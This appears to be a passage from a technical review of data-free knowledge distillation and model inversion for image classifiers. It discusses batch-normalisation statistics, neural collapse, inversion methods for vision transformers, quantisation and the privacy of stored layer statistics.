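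A more serious complication is that a convolutional generator probably favours smooth, image-like pictures from the start, so it already does much of what shallow statistics would otherwise do. DeepInversion changes the pixels directly and has only a weak image prior, so shallow statistics may matter more there. The experiment also doesn't establish which blocks are necessary, only which are sufficient. He and colleagues did not try matching every block except the deepest, and if they had, the layers just before it might have made up for its absence.

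To explain the trend, He and colleagues took the mean and standard deviation of every channel in a block for each of a set of real images, then plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. In shallow blocks the ten CIFAR-10 classes were mixed. In the vision transformer, ships, cars, trucks and frogs formed groups by the sixth block, and all ten classes were separate by the last. The researchers conclude that batch-normalisation statistics work because the deep ones contain information about the classes, and they use this to motivate UniDFKD, a replacement for networks without stored statistics.

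But the plots show the statistics of single images, whereas a batch-normalisation layer stores one mean and one variance per channel, averaged over all classes. Averaging hides the ten clusters, so it is not obvious how matching the averages could put a synthetic frog near the real frogs.

### Neural collapse

He and colleagues' answer depends on a regularity in the last layer of trained classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets and kept training after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly. As training continued, four things happened together:

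- The features of all training images in a class moved towards a single point, the class centre.
- The class centres moved to equal distances from their common mean, with equal and maximally wide angles between them.
- The classifier's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's centre.
- The classifier's decision came to agree with choosing the nearest class centre.

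They call this neural collapse. It can be expressed through the covariance of the features, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

The between-class part measures how far the class centres lie from one another, and the within-class part, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, measures how far the images of a class scatter around their centre. Under collapse, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ shrinks towards zero, so nearly all the remaining variance is between classes.

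Papyan and colleagues measured this in the last-layer features of training images. The classes were equally large, and training lasted 300 or 350 passes without data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

### Why the deepest statistics can fix the class centres

Suppose we have two classes and two channels, and the features have collapsed to the points (3, 4) for dogs and (−3, −4) for cats. Both channels have a mean of 0, and their variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25, which is also the squared distance of each centre from the mean.

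Matching these statistics is not enough, because features at (−3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same channel means and variances as the real features. But the classifier scores an image by how far its feature lies along the line through the two centres. A real dog's feature lies 5 units along this line in the dog direction. A feature at (−3, 4) lies only 1.4 units along it, so an image with that feature has a higher classification loss.

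If the synthetic images must also have a loss as low as real images, they must lie, on average, at least 5 units along the line in the direction of their own class. This uses up a variance of 25, which is all that the matched statistics allow. No variance remains for a sideways shift or scatter within a class, so every synthetic dog must lie at (3, 4).

He and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and channels. Let $z$ be an image's feature vector, measured from the mean of the real features, and $c_y$ the centre of its class, measured in the same way. The mean squared distance between them is

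$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z - c_y \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert c_y \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle z, c_y \rangle$$

The variance of the class centres is $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert c_y \rVert^2$. If the real features have collapsed, matching the statistics makes $\mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2$ at most $V$. A classification loss as low as on real images makes $\mathbb{E}\langle z, c_y \rangle$ at least $V$. The mean squared distance between $z$ and $c_y$ is therefore at most $V + V - 2V = 0$.

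If the loss is slightly higher, the features may lie slightly off their centres. In the example, if the average along the line is 4.9 units instead of 5, the mean squared distance from the centres can be 25 + 25 − 2 × 5 × 4.9 = 1.

Statistics averaged over all classes can still help to place the features of each class. The classification loss determines the direction in which a feature lies, but by itself it puts no limit on directions that don't affect the classifier's output. There are many such directions when a layer has 512 channels and the classifier distinguishes ten classes. Matching the variances limits the total variance over all directions, including these.

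A drawback of the ideal case is that the teacher gives every synthetic dog the same probabilities, because they all have the same last-layer feature. The student then learns nothing from the teacher about differences between dogs, and any variety has to come from the images themselves.

### How well real networks meet the conditions

The proof tolerates imperfect collapse, but not much of it. Let $r$ be the squared scatter of real features around their class centres, as a share of $V$. He and colleagues' bound on the mean squared distance then includes an allowance of

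$$(2\sqrt{r} + r)\,V$$

The allowance is about 2% of $V$ for $r = 0.0001$, 21% for $r = 0.01$ and 300% for $r = 1$. At $r = 1$ the bound is useless, because synthetic features with the right total variance but no relation to their labels would be just as far from their centres. The bound also grows with errors in matching the variances, which it multiplies by the square root of the number of channels (about 23 for 512 channels).

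*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in Papyan and colleagues' measurements is about 10⁻⁴ for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet. If $r$ is near these ratios, the bound is informative for digits but not for ImageNet, so the single-block trend on ImageNet-100 may have another cause.

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is better. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that a ResNet-18's features collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images, though not on test images. Collapse on the training images matters here because the stored statistics come from them. The features of VGG networks did not fully collapse even on the training images. Training a ResNet-18 on more CIFAR-10 images also left more scatter within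 the classes.

He and colleagues trained their own teachers under conditions less favourable to collapse than Papyan and colleagues did. The ResNet-34 had 200 passes over the training data with random crops and flips. The vision transformer had 300 passes with strong augmentation, which *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* lists as a hindrance to collapse. That augmentation included mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. According to *Pushing Boundaries* (2024), the last-layer features of same-class blends still gather at evenly spaced points, but those of different-class blends lie in channels between the points.

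Transformers may also collapse slowly. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer took at least 400 passes over handwritten digits, a much easier dataset, to bring its measure of within-class scatter below 0.05. The measure was still above 0.01 after 800 passes. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard number of training steps on two image and two text datasets.

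The proof also assumes that the features at different positions in an image are nearly equal, although a photograph usually has an object in one place and background in another. It further assumes that the classifier uses the average of the features over all positions. A ResNet's classifier does this, but the vision transformer's classifier uses one extra token instead.

He et al. give an example of what can happen without collapse. Each image has an object and a background, and the last layer has features for both. In real images the background is unrelated to the object, and the teacher's output does not depend on the background. In the synthetic images, dogs always have the "dog" background and cats the "cat" background. Each channel by itself has the same mean and variance in both sets, so the synthetic images match the last layer's statistics exactly.

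Suppose the background signal is twice as strong as the object signal. A student trained from zero weights to match the teacher's outputs gets 20% of its score from the object and 80% from the background. It matches the teacher perfectly on the synthetic images, but it classifies a real dog on a "cat" background as a cat, so with two classes it does no better than guessing. The proof does not rule this out, because here the real features of a class vary with the background and have not collapsed.

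Neural collapse is therefore a plausible explanation for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a weaker one for the other cases. It also describes only the end of the network, whereas student accuracy rose gradually with depth. A preliminary result from Hui and colleagues fits this gradual rise. In a small, fully connected network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, the layer before it collapsed later and less, and the first layer collapsed least.

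### Which features occur, and which occur together

Shallow layers also store means and variances, and synthetic images can match them just as closely. But the statistics of separate channels record how often each feature occurs, not which features occur at the same place. Later layers depend on these combinations. For example, an ear suggests a dog when it is next to an eye, but not when it is alone in a corner.

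He and colleagues construct a small network to prove that this can make shallow statistics useless. The simplest version has two classes, dog and cat, and each image has only two positions. The first layer has four channels for each class. Two respond to parts of the animal, labelled ear and eye, and two to textures, labelled A and B. The second layer combines the channels in two detectors, using ReLU units. The table shows the dog channels for a dog image, where a comma separates the values at the two positions.

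| | Real dog | Synthetic "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Eye | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Texture A | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Texture B | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Part detector: 4 × ReLU(ear + eye − 1.5) | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Texture detector: 3 × ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Dog score (detectors added, then averaged over positions) | 1 | 1.5 |

In the real dog image, the ear and the eye are at the same position, so the part detector responds. The two textures always have opposite signs there, so they cancel. In the synthetic image, the ear and the eye are at different positions, so the part detector stays at zero. The textures have the same sign, so the texture detector responds instead. The cat score is 0 for both images.

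The first-layer statistics are the same for both, so the statistics penalty on this layer is exactly zero. In either image, the ear channel and the eye channel each contain one 1 and one 0, while each texture channel contains one +1 and one −1. If half the images are dogs, the ear channel has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875 in both sets.

The synthetic image has a lower classification loss than the real dog image. If the logits are four times the scores, the real image has logits of 4 and 0 and a loss of 0.018, while the synthetic image has logits of 6 and 0 and a loss of 0.0025. Multiplying the scores by a larger number brings both losses arbitrarily close to zero, so a stricter classification loss would not distinguish synthetic images from real ones.

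Now a student learns one set of weights for the part detectors and another for the texture detectors, both starting at zero. On the synthetic images the part detectors are always zero, so their weights never change and the student learns to copy the teacher from the textures alone. On real images the texture detectors are always zero and the part detectors' weights are still zero, so the student gives both classes a score of zero and can't tell dogs from cats.

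The second layer's statistics do differ, with each class's channel averaging 0.5 over the real images and 0.75 over the synthetic ones.

This network shows that a perfect match in a shallow layer, together with a very low classification loss, guarantees nothing about the layers above. He and colleagues designed it to fail, so it doesn't show how often trained networks fail this way. Deep statistics omit combinations too, as the features at (−3, 4) and (3, −4) showed. But the last layer's features go directly into a weighted sum, so the classification loss can supply the missing information there. A shallow layer's features pass through further nonlinear layers first, and many combinations lead to the same low loss.

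Storing covariances between channels would preserve more information. In the example, the covariance of the ear and eye channels is +0.1875 for the real images and −0.0625 for the synthetic ones, so a penalty on covariances would detect the separated parts. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) stored the means and covariances of every layer, after finding that many different inputs gave the same top-layer activations and that matching only these activations did not train an accurate student. This method had no generator or loss term for variety to narrow down the images, which may explain why its finding seems to contradict the single-block result. Covariances also require storing many more values, since a layer with 512 channels has 512 variances but 131,328 variances and covariances together. Even covariances describe only pairs of channels, and a later layer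 may respond to combinations of three or more.

According to *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025), matching the statistics of a whole dataset often produces images that mix several classes and makes the classes harder to separate. *STARS* (2026) questions whether means and variances are sufficient when the student is a spiking network, whose units fire only once their accumulated input passes a threshold. A channel that alternates between −1 and +1 has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian channel, but it never exceeds a threshold of 2, which the Gaussian channel exceeds 2.3% of the time.

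### A good student does not imply natural images

He and colleagues say the deep statistics enforce semantic content, meaning what an image shows, but their measurements don't establish that a person would see that content in the images. T-FID overlaps with the matched statistics even more than ordinary FID does, because it uses the teacher's own deep features, so a lower score is almost guaranteed. Student accuracy is more independent of those statistics, but DAFL's unrecognisable images also trained a good student.

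Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, went further and trained students on pictures that nobody had optimised to resemble the training data. Some were abstract patterns from short graphics programs called shaders, some were randomly coloured circles, squares and triangles, and some were pure noise. They kept 50,000 pictures of each kind, balanced as far as possible across the classes the teacher assigned, and altered them heavily during training. The table gives the accuracy on real test images of a ResNet-18 student trained with a ResNet-50 teacher.

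| Images used to train the student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training images | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% |
| Shader patterns | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% |
| Random shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% |
| Noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% |

On CIFAR-10, the shader patterns lower student accuracy by only two percentage points. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak and Mopuri, 2020) had already found that unrelated images can work surprisingly well if they are balanced across the teacher's classes. High student accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore very weak evidence that the synthesised images are realistic. The single-block results on ImageNet-100 are somewhat better evidence, because students trained on unnatural images fall further behind when there are more classes to tell apart.

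He and colleagues show images that Fang and colleagues' method produced from the vision transformer without any statistics, and describe them as "fragmented high-frequency patterns". The student that reached 84.19% on CIFAR-10 was nevertheless trained on such images.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether matching a photograph's activations in a deep layer makes an image look natural. They started from white noise and changed the pixels until a chosen layer's activations nearly matched those for a particular photograph. They did this at several depths in ten ImageNet-style classifiers and asked people to assign each result to one of 16 categories. People recognised the images less well as the matched layer got deeper. For the last layers, their accuracy was close to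 chance and many of the images looked like noise, although the networks still recognised them as well as the original photographs.

Feather and colleagues matched individual activations, which is much stricter than matching statistics, because if every activation agrees with a photograph's, the means and variances agree too. Suppose someone made an image for each photograph in a large, varied sample, matching the photograph's activations at the input to a network's last block. These images would have practically the same last-block statistics as the photographs and a similarly low classification loss, but people would recognise very little in them. So matching the deepest statistics doesn't guarantee natural-looking pixels, even when the match is perfect and the features lie exactly where those of real images do.

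Images optimised to match a photograph's activations in the early layers, by contrast, stayed close to the original. This suggests that early layers contain information about appearance that later layers have lost, and a student's accuracy may not reveal whether a synthetic image contains that information. Matching shallow statistics might not have the same effect, because individual activations also fix where everything is in the image, and channel averages discard that.

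Feather and colleagues also found that people tended to recognise the images that other networks recognised, so cross-network accuracy has some value as a substitute for human ratings, at least for images of this kind. He and colleagues used neither human ratings nor cross-network accuracy to assess their single-block images. The shallow statistics may therefore still contribute much to making the images look natural, even though they add very little to a student's accuracy.

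## Networks that store no batch statistics

Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, so they store no batch statistics for synthetic images to match. For these networks, DeepInversion is effectively DeepDream. On ImageNet-100, He et al. found that a student trained on DeepInversion images from a vision transformer reached only 3.60% accuracy, compared with 83.20% for training on real photographs and 1% for guessing.

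### Augmentations instead of penalties

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, dropped every penalty, even total variation, and minimised only the classification loss. To keep noise out, they altered the image at random before each step and let it grow from a small patch. They tuned the settings once, on an ordinary ResNet-50, and then used them for dozens of networks. The method combines five techniques:

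- Jitter shifts the image at random, as in DeepInversion.
- Zoom starts at a low resolution and enlarges the image in stages, so that the overall structure forms before the texture.
- Centring optimises a patch in the middle first and then adds a border of random noise around it. Without it, parts of the object tend to scatter towards the edges.
- ColorShift multiplies each colour channel by a random factor and subtracts a random amount.
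- Ensembling averages the loss over up to 32 colour-shifted copies of the image.

For a picture 224 pixels wide, the search begins with 28 × 28 pixels of noise. The first stage enlarges this to 42 × 42, pads it with noise to 56 × 56, and takes 400 steps. Six more stages do the same, each adding 28 pixels to the width. The seven stages take 2,800 steps in total, which means 89,600 passes through the network with 32 copies at each step.

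ColorShift replaces a channel $x$ by $\sigma x - \mu$, with $\mu$ between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ between $1/e$ and $e$. A pixel value of 0.5 can become anything from −0.82 to 2.36, so a pattern that works only at one brightness or contrast fails on most shifted copies. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this pushes the search towards meaningful shapes, because convincing colours no longer help. Their main evidence is pictures of a cash machine generated from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Without ColorShift, a weak total variation penalty left noise and a strong one blurred the picture. With ColorShift, the weight of the penalty hardly mattered, and the search worked even without the penalty. But an adversarially trained network is an easy test, since its images tend to be recognisable anyway.

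For a numerical comparison, they made one image per ImageNet class from a vision transformer and from ResMLP, a network of fully connected layers that also works on patches. They then averaged the accuracy of many classifiers, apparently including the inverted network itself, on these images.

| Inverted network | Method | Inception Score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Plug-In Inversion | 28.2 | 77.0% |
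| Vision transformer | DeepDream | 2.7 | 35.2% |
| ResMLP | Plug-In Inversion | 6.8 | 49.2% |
| ResMLP | DeepDream | 3.3 | 51.3% |

Accuracy improved greatly for the transformer but not for ResMLP. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that DeepDream's penalty weights need tuning for each network, so part of the transformer's gain may come from running DeepDream with weights that did not suit the transformer.

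On an ordinary ResNet-50, which stores batch statistics that DeepInversion can use, DeepInversion gave more natural colours and textures, while Plug-In Inversion gave clearer, better-placed objects. When DeepInversion started from a finished Plug-In image, it largely kept the object and corrected the colours. This comparison covers only a few classes, judged by eye, but it fits the suspicion that stored statistics improve an image's appearance in ways that student accuracy doesn't measure.

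### All resolutions at once

Zoom works through the resolutions in order, whereas *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) optimises them together. The image is a sum of components ranging from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, and a tanh function keeps pixel values within the valid range. The objective combines several CLIP models and several random alterations of the image.

A row of four pixels illustrates why the sum favours smooth images. Suppose one value covers all four pixels, two values cover two pixels each, and four values cover one pixel each. If the gradient is $g$ at every pixel, the gradients are $4g$ for the first value, $2g$ for each of the next two, and $g$ for each of the last four. Ignoring the tanh, a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ then moves every pixel by $7\eta g$. If the gradient alternates between $g$ and $-g$, it cancels in the two coarser components, and each pixel moves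 by only $\eta g$. Smooth changes therefore grow seven times as fast as the finest pattern. As with scaled Fourier coordinates, this changes the path of the search without excluding any image, because the finest component can still represent pure noise.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* reports that the power at spatial frequency $f$ in a generated image falls roughly as $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs. This is evidence of a natural mix of coarse and fine detail, but a random cloud pattern can have the same spectrum. Several CLIP models shape each image together, so the spectrum doesn't show what any one of them has learned.

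### Measuring the missing statistics

Anyone who still has the training images can compute the statistics from them. Luo, Rui and colleagues (2025) did this in *InvCoSS* for a vision transformer trained in turn on clinical reports, chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and tissue images. The network learned to fill in hidden parts of its input, without class labels. After each imaging stage, they passed the whole dataset through the network once and stored the means and variances of the activations in each block. In later stages, a generator produced images that matched these values, and the network was trained on them to avoid forgetting.

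Batch normalisation averages over both images and positions, but Luo and colleagues averaged only over images, which gives a separate mean for each channel at each position. With the usual 16-pixel patches, a transformer of this size has 196 positions and 768 channels, so each block has 150,528 means, as many as there are values in a 224 × 224 colour image. The means and variances of all 12 blocks come to 3.6 million numbers. Averaging over positions too would have reduced this to 18,432. Luo and colleagues still needed between 7 and 590 times less storage than MedCoSS, a method that keeps 5% of the real images.

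Averaged over nine medical tasks, their network scored 89.17, against 89.03 for MedCoSS and 86.88 for the best earlier method that kept no real data. In a separate test, a network pre-trained solely on 10,000 synthetic X-rays reached 92.27% in classifying chest X-rays, compared with 82.36% without pre-training and 95.55% after pre-training on the full set of real ones. The synthetic images contain useful information, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the statistics, because Luo and colleagues included them in every version of the loss they tested. Adding total variation and a penalty on similar images to the loss raised the average over six tasks from 86.12 to 88.03.

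*Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stores means and standard deviations for the blocks of CLIP's image encoder and uses them to invert the encoder one block at a time. The method starts from a target output for the last block and searches for an input that produces it while matching the stored statistics. That input becomes the target for the block before, and so on down to the pixels. A final optimisation through the whole network corrects the accumulated errors. The block-by-block stage takes 200 steps, each needing less compute than a full-network step, and the final stage takes 600. Inversion from random noise took 3,400 steps.

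Tong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by teaching CLIP ten groups of classes in succession. Final accuracy was 79.40% without synthetic images and 79.57% with images from ordinary inversion of the whole network. It rose to 80.53% when the target features followed the distribution of real ones, and to 81.06% when the search also began block by block. The largest gain came from matching the distribution of real features. To do this, they stored a Gaussian distribution per class and a small network trained on real features, which is considerably more than a batch-normalisation layer stores.

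### Whether this is data-free

Both groups call their methods data-free, and Tong and colleagues argue that the stored layer statistics are too compressed to identify any of the original data. Synthesis needs no images, but someone has to compute the statistics before deleting the images. Batch normalisation also measures real data, but it does so during training, so anyone who downloads the network also gets the statistics. Someone who downloads an ordinary vision transformer gets none and has no data from which to compute them. Stored statistics therefore suit continual learning, where the same hospital or company trains the network and later needs the old data, but they don't help to distil a network that someone else has published.

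The statistics reveal more about each image when they average fewer images. A mean over 300,000 X-rays reveals little about any one patient, but a mean over a single X-ray is just that X-ray's own activations. Separate means for each position also preserve more of an image's layout than means pooled across positions. Luo and colleagues argue that their synthetic scans protect patients because they lack fine detail, but a blurred scan can still show distinctive anatomy. Their method inverts only images, so they still replayed real clinical reports, and the complete procedure is not data-free even by their own standard.

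### Inverting fewer patches

Inverting a transformer is slow. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) reports that inverting 128 images from DeiT-Base, a standard vision transformer, takes about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. It gives the number of operations in each block as $12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$, where $N$ is the number of patches and $d$ is the width. With 196 patches and a width of 768, the second term is about 4% of the total, so halving the number of patches roughly halves the number of operations.

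Sparse model inversion, an earlier method, uses this by gradually dropping the patches that receive least attention in the network's prediction, on the theory that they slow the search and hinder the transfer of knowledge. Heo and Choi tested the theory by keeping different patches, about a quarter of the total each time, and fine-tuning a DeiT-Base on 32 of the resulting CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 92.52% with the patches that received most attention, 92.75% with those that received least, and 92.74% with random ones. This is a weak test, because 32 images can only adjust a network that is already well trained. The images themselves are more informative, because when the search kept only a fixed region at the top, a bee was visible there after 4,000 steps but not after 2,000.

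Patch Rebirth therefore keeps the patches that sparse inversion would discard. At intervals, it removes the patches with the most attention, saves them as a finished sparse picture, and continues with the rest. One run can produce seven pictures of 28 patches each.

| Method | Steps per second | Memory | ImageNet accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 1.10 | 23.42 GB | 80.19% |
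| Sparse inversion, a seventh of the patches | 5.58 | 4.61 GB | 79.53% |
| Patch Rebirth, seven pictures per run | 11.81 | 2.68 GB | 80.01% |

The speeds in the table appear to be per sparse picture. If equal groups of patches leave at equal intervals, the network processes four sevenths of the patches on average, so a run takes 57% as many operations as an ordinary one. That is 8.2% for each of the seven pictures, close to the 8.0% that Heo and Choi report. For the same number of finished patches, Patch Rebirth is then about 1.75 times as fast as ordinary inversion, rather than ten times.

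The accuracies are for DeiT-Base after its weights were reduced to 4 bits each using the synthetic images; the uncompressed network reaches 81.7%. They differ little, and sparse inversion's two runs differed by about as much as the two sparse methods did. None of these methods replaces the missing statistics either. They minimise only the classification loss and total variation, so they reduce the computation DeepDream needs for transformers but add no information about real images.

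### Guidance from words and positions

UniDFKD, by He and colleagues, adds information through explicit assumptions about what the images should contain and where. A language model writes 200 captions for each class from the class name alone, and the text encoder of an open version of CLIP turns them into vectors. About 100 per class remain after filtering. For each image, the generator receives one of these vectors, chosen at random, in every block. This is meant to keep the classes distinct and the images within each class varied.

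The guidance on position uses a map of the evidence for each class $c$:

$$M_c(i,j) = R(i,j) \cdot w_c$$

Here $R(i,j)$ is the network's last feature vector at position $(i,j)$, and $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for the class. In a network that averages its features over positions, the mean of this map is the class logit, apart from a constant. Maps with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 therefore give the same logit, so the classification loss does not distinguish between them. He and colleagues average the maps over a batch and penalise any difference in shape from a smooth bump near the centre of the image. During the student's training, another penalty makes its map for each image resemble the teacher's.

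NAYER, the strongest earlier method tested against UniDFKD, gives its generator a text vector for the class name, but only at the input. Across three datasets, UniDFKD outperformed NAYER by an average of 17.23 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same family of networks, and by 24.49 points when they came from different families. The table gives student accuracy on ImageNet-100 for teacher-student pairs within each family. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows.

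| Source of images | ResNet-34 (batch norm.) | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 55.98% | 19.36% | 3.60% | 3.28% |
| NAYER | 78.60% | 39.10% | 39.30% | 29.76% |
| UniDFKD | 83.08% | 83.40% | 71.16% | 71.00% |
| Real photographs | 84.72% | 86.27% | 83.20% | 88.30% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from networks without batch normalisation. Within families, it averages 22.5 points for the three layer-normalised teachers and 1.5 points for the ResNet-34, for which every method compared also matched the stored statistics. Some of the gain comes from making the student copy the teacher's maps. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, this raised accuracy from 82.45% to 88.29% without changing how the generator made the images.

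The outside text encoder makes only a small difference. In the same setting, UniDFKD reached 92.69% without captions or a text encoder and 93.91% with them. An encoder trained only on text did as well as CLIP's, which is evidence against the idea that CLIP was supplying information memorised from real pictures. He and colleagues regard an outside model as compatible with data-free distillation if it can't generate images of the classes by itself, which allows a text encoder but excludes an image generator. The rule is harder to apply to a complete CLIP model, because it wasn't trained to generate images, yet *Direct Ascent Synthesis* obtains them from it. Captions make the images less reliable as evidence of what the teacher has learned, because a caption can mention a leash or a beach that the teacher never learned to recognise.

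The assumption about position suits photographs of single objects, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for crowded scenes, tissue samples or satellite images. The exact shape of the target map seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer, accuracy was 93.91% with the central bump, 93.20% with a completely flat map and 90.60% with a map that pushed the evidence towards the borders. The full ImageNet is still much harder. With synthetic images equal to 5% of the training set, a student transformer reached 36.32%, which is about twice NAYER's 18.27% but still far too low for a usable classifier.

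### Is batch normalisation necessary?

Statistics can be matched without batch-normalisation layers, which are only a convenient place to store them. When He and colleagues computed a vision transformer's statistics from real images, matching them improved the student much as it does with a ResNet. The statistics can also come from a network other than the one being inverted. GradViT, an attack that reconstructs private images from a transformer's gradients, does this using statistics from a separate convolutional network.

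It is less clear whether assumptions can fully replace the stored batch statistics. UniDFKD's small gain for the ResNet-34 suggests that its guidance provides much of the same information as the stored statistics, and for ConvNeXt the guidance alone brings the student within 3 points of one trained on real photographs. For the vision transformer and Swin, gaps of 12 and 17 points remain. These networks differ from a ResNet in much more than normalisation, so the gaps can't be attributed to the missing statistics alone. A cleaner test would invert two copies of the same architecture, one trained with batch normalisation and the other with layer normalisation.

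## Training on the synthetic images: quantisation and dataset condensation

Quantisation and dataset condensation both fit a network to synthetic images, and the images' usefulness depends only on how well that network performs on real photographs. Quantisation stores an existing network's weights and activations in fewer bits. Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one for training a new network from scratch.

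### Fewer bits per number

A trained network normally uses 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces them with integers of $k$ bits, often 8 or 4, which saves memory and allows simpler hardware. The program chooses a range from $a$ to $b$, clips every value outside it, and divides it into equal steps of size

$$\Delta = \frac{b-a}{2^k-1}$$

The range of the weights is known from the network, but the range of the activations depends on the images. Suppose a layer's activations on photographs lie between −1 and 7. With 4 bits, the quantisation steps are 8/15 = 0.53 wide. If the range is instead measured on unnatural images that push the activations up to 40, the steps are 41/15 = 2.73 wide, and the activations from photographs fall on only four of the 16 levels.

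Choosing the ranges is called calibration, and at 8 bits it is often sufficient. At 4 bits or fewer, the rounding errors add up, and the quantised network usually needs fine-tuning as a student, with the original network as its teacher. The student starts from the teacher's rounded weights, so it has much less to learn than a network trained from scratch.

### Logits, statistics or both

Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019), in *The Knowledge Within*, compared four kinds of synthetic image for both steps. The simplest was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training pixels. The second came from logit maximisation, with the loss

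$$\exp(-S_c/\tau) + \text{mean squared difference between the image and a blurred copy}$$

up to the weights of the terms. Here $\tau$ is a scale, and the exponential weakens the incentive to raise the logit once it is already high. The third kind used only the stored statistics, without a class label or an image prior. Its loss is the average divergence over the $N$ batch-normalisation layers:

$$J_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(\mu_l, \sigma_l^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_l, \hat\sigma_l^2)\bigr)$$

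where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the stored values and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ those of the synthetic batch. For one channel, this is the divergence that Smith and colleagues later used. It punishes too little variation more than too much. If the means agree, a variance ten times the stored one costs 0.70, and a variance of a tenth costs 3.35. The fourth kind of image combined the statistics with the logit loss.

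The table gives accuracy on real test images after fine-tuning with 4-bit weights and activations, although some layers stayed at 8 bits. The ImageNet networks had ten training images per class and the CIFAR-100 network had 50.

| Images for fine-tuning | ResNet-18, ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 63.98% | 36.95% | 63.59% | 64.80% |
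| Logit only | 62.80% | 53.13% | 63.98% | 53.64% |
| Statistics only | 67.98% | 66.40% | 71.26% | 79.21% |
| Logit and statistics | 68.06% | 66.07% | 70.72% | 78.88% |
| Real training images | 68.63% | 68.50% | 71.08% | 81.70% |
| *Before quantisation* | 69.75% | 71.88% | 74.65% | 83.69% |

Statistics-only images come within about 2.5 points of real images, and adding the logit hardly changes the result. Logit-only images are worse than plain noise for two of the four networks, and they also give poor ranges. When Haroush and colleagues calibrated the ResNet-18 without fine-tuning it, it reached 38.25% with logit-only images, 53.02% with noise and 55.29% with statistics-only images.

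Details of the method may explain some of this. Fine-tuning on noise worked only after Haroush and colleagues froze the student's batch-normalisation layers, because the noise would otherwise have overwritten the stored statistics. They mention freezing the layers only for noise, so the logit-only images may have corrupted the student's statistics. The logit method is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, a narrower blur raised calibration accuracy from 87.44% to 89.22%, as good as with real images.

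The statistics-only images heavily favoured some classes because their loss had no class term. Adding the logit term corrected the imbalance, but the only benefit was slightly smaller losses on the neglected classes. A quantised student can already distinguish the classes, so it seems to need mainly inputs that produce natural activations. Success in this test is therefore weak evidence that the images show recognisable objects.

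*Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* removed 75% of the weights from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which cut its accuracy from 93.28% to 73.29%. Fine-tuning on 1,024 DeepInversion images restored it to 93.10%. The paper didn't compare these images with noise or real images, so the result doesn't show how much their content mattered.

### What the divergence detects

Haroush and colleagues also tracked $J_{\mathrm{KL}}$ during logit maximisation on a CIFAR-10 network and found that it fell at first, then rose. When they minimised $J_{\mathrm{KL}}$ instead, the images became smoother, although the loss contained no smoothness term. This is direct evidence that logit maximisation drives activations away from their usual statistics, and that matching those statistics suppresses some of the noise. They also saved images at different stages of the optimisation and found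 that students learned better from images with lower divergence.

They then measured $J_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for whole datasets. On the CIFAR-10 network, the divergence was 21.7 times that of the CIFAR-10 training images for noise, 6.6 times for handwritten digits, and 1.3 times for photographs from STL-10, a similar dataset. CIFAR-100 pictures show different classes but matched the CIFAR-10 statistics as well as the CIFAR-10 pictures did, so a low divergence doesn't show that the images contain the right classes.

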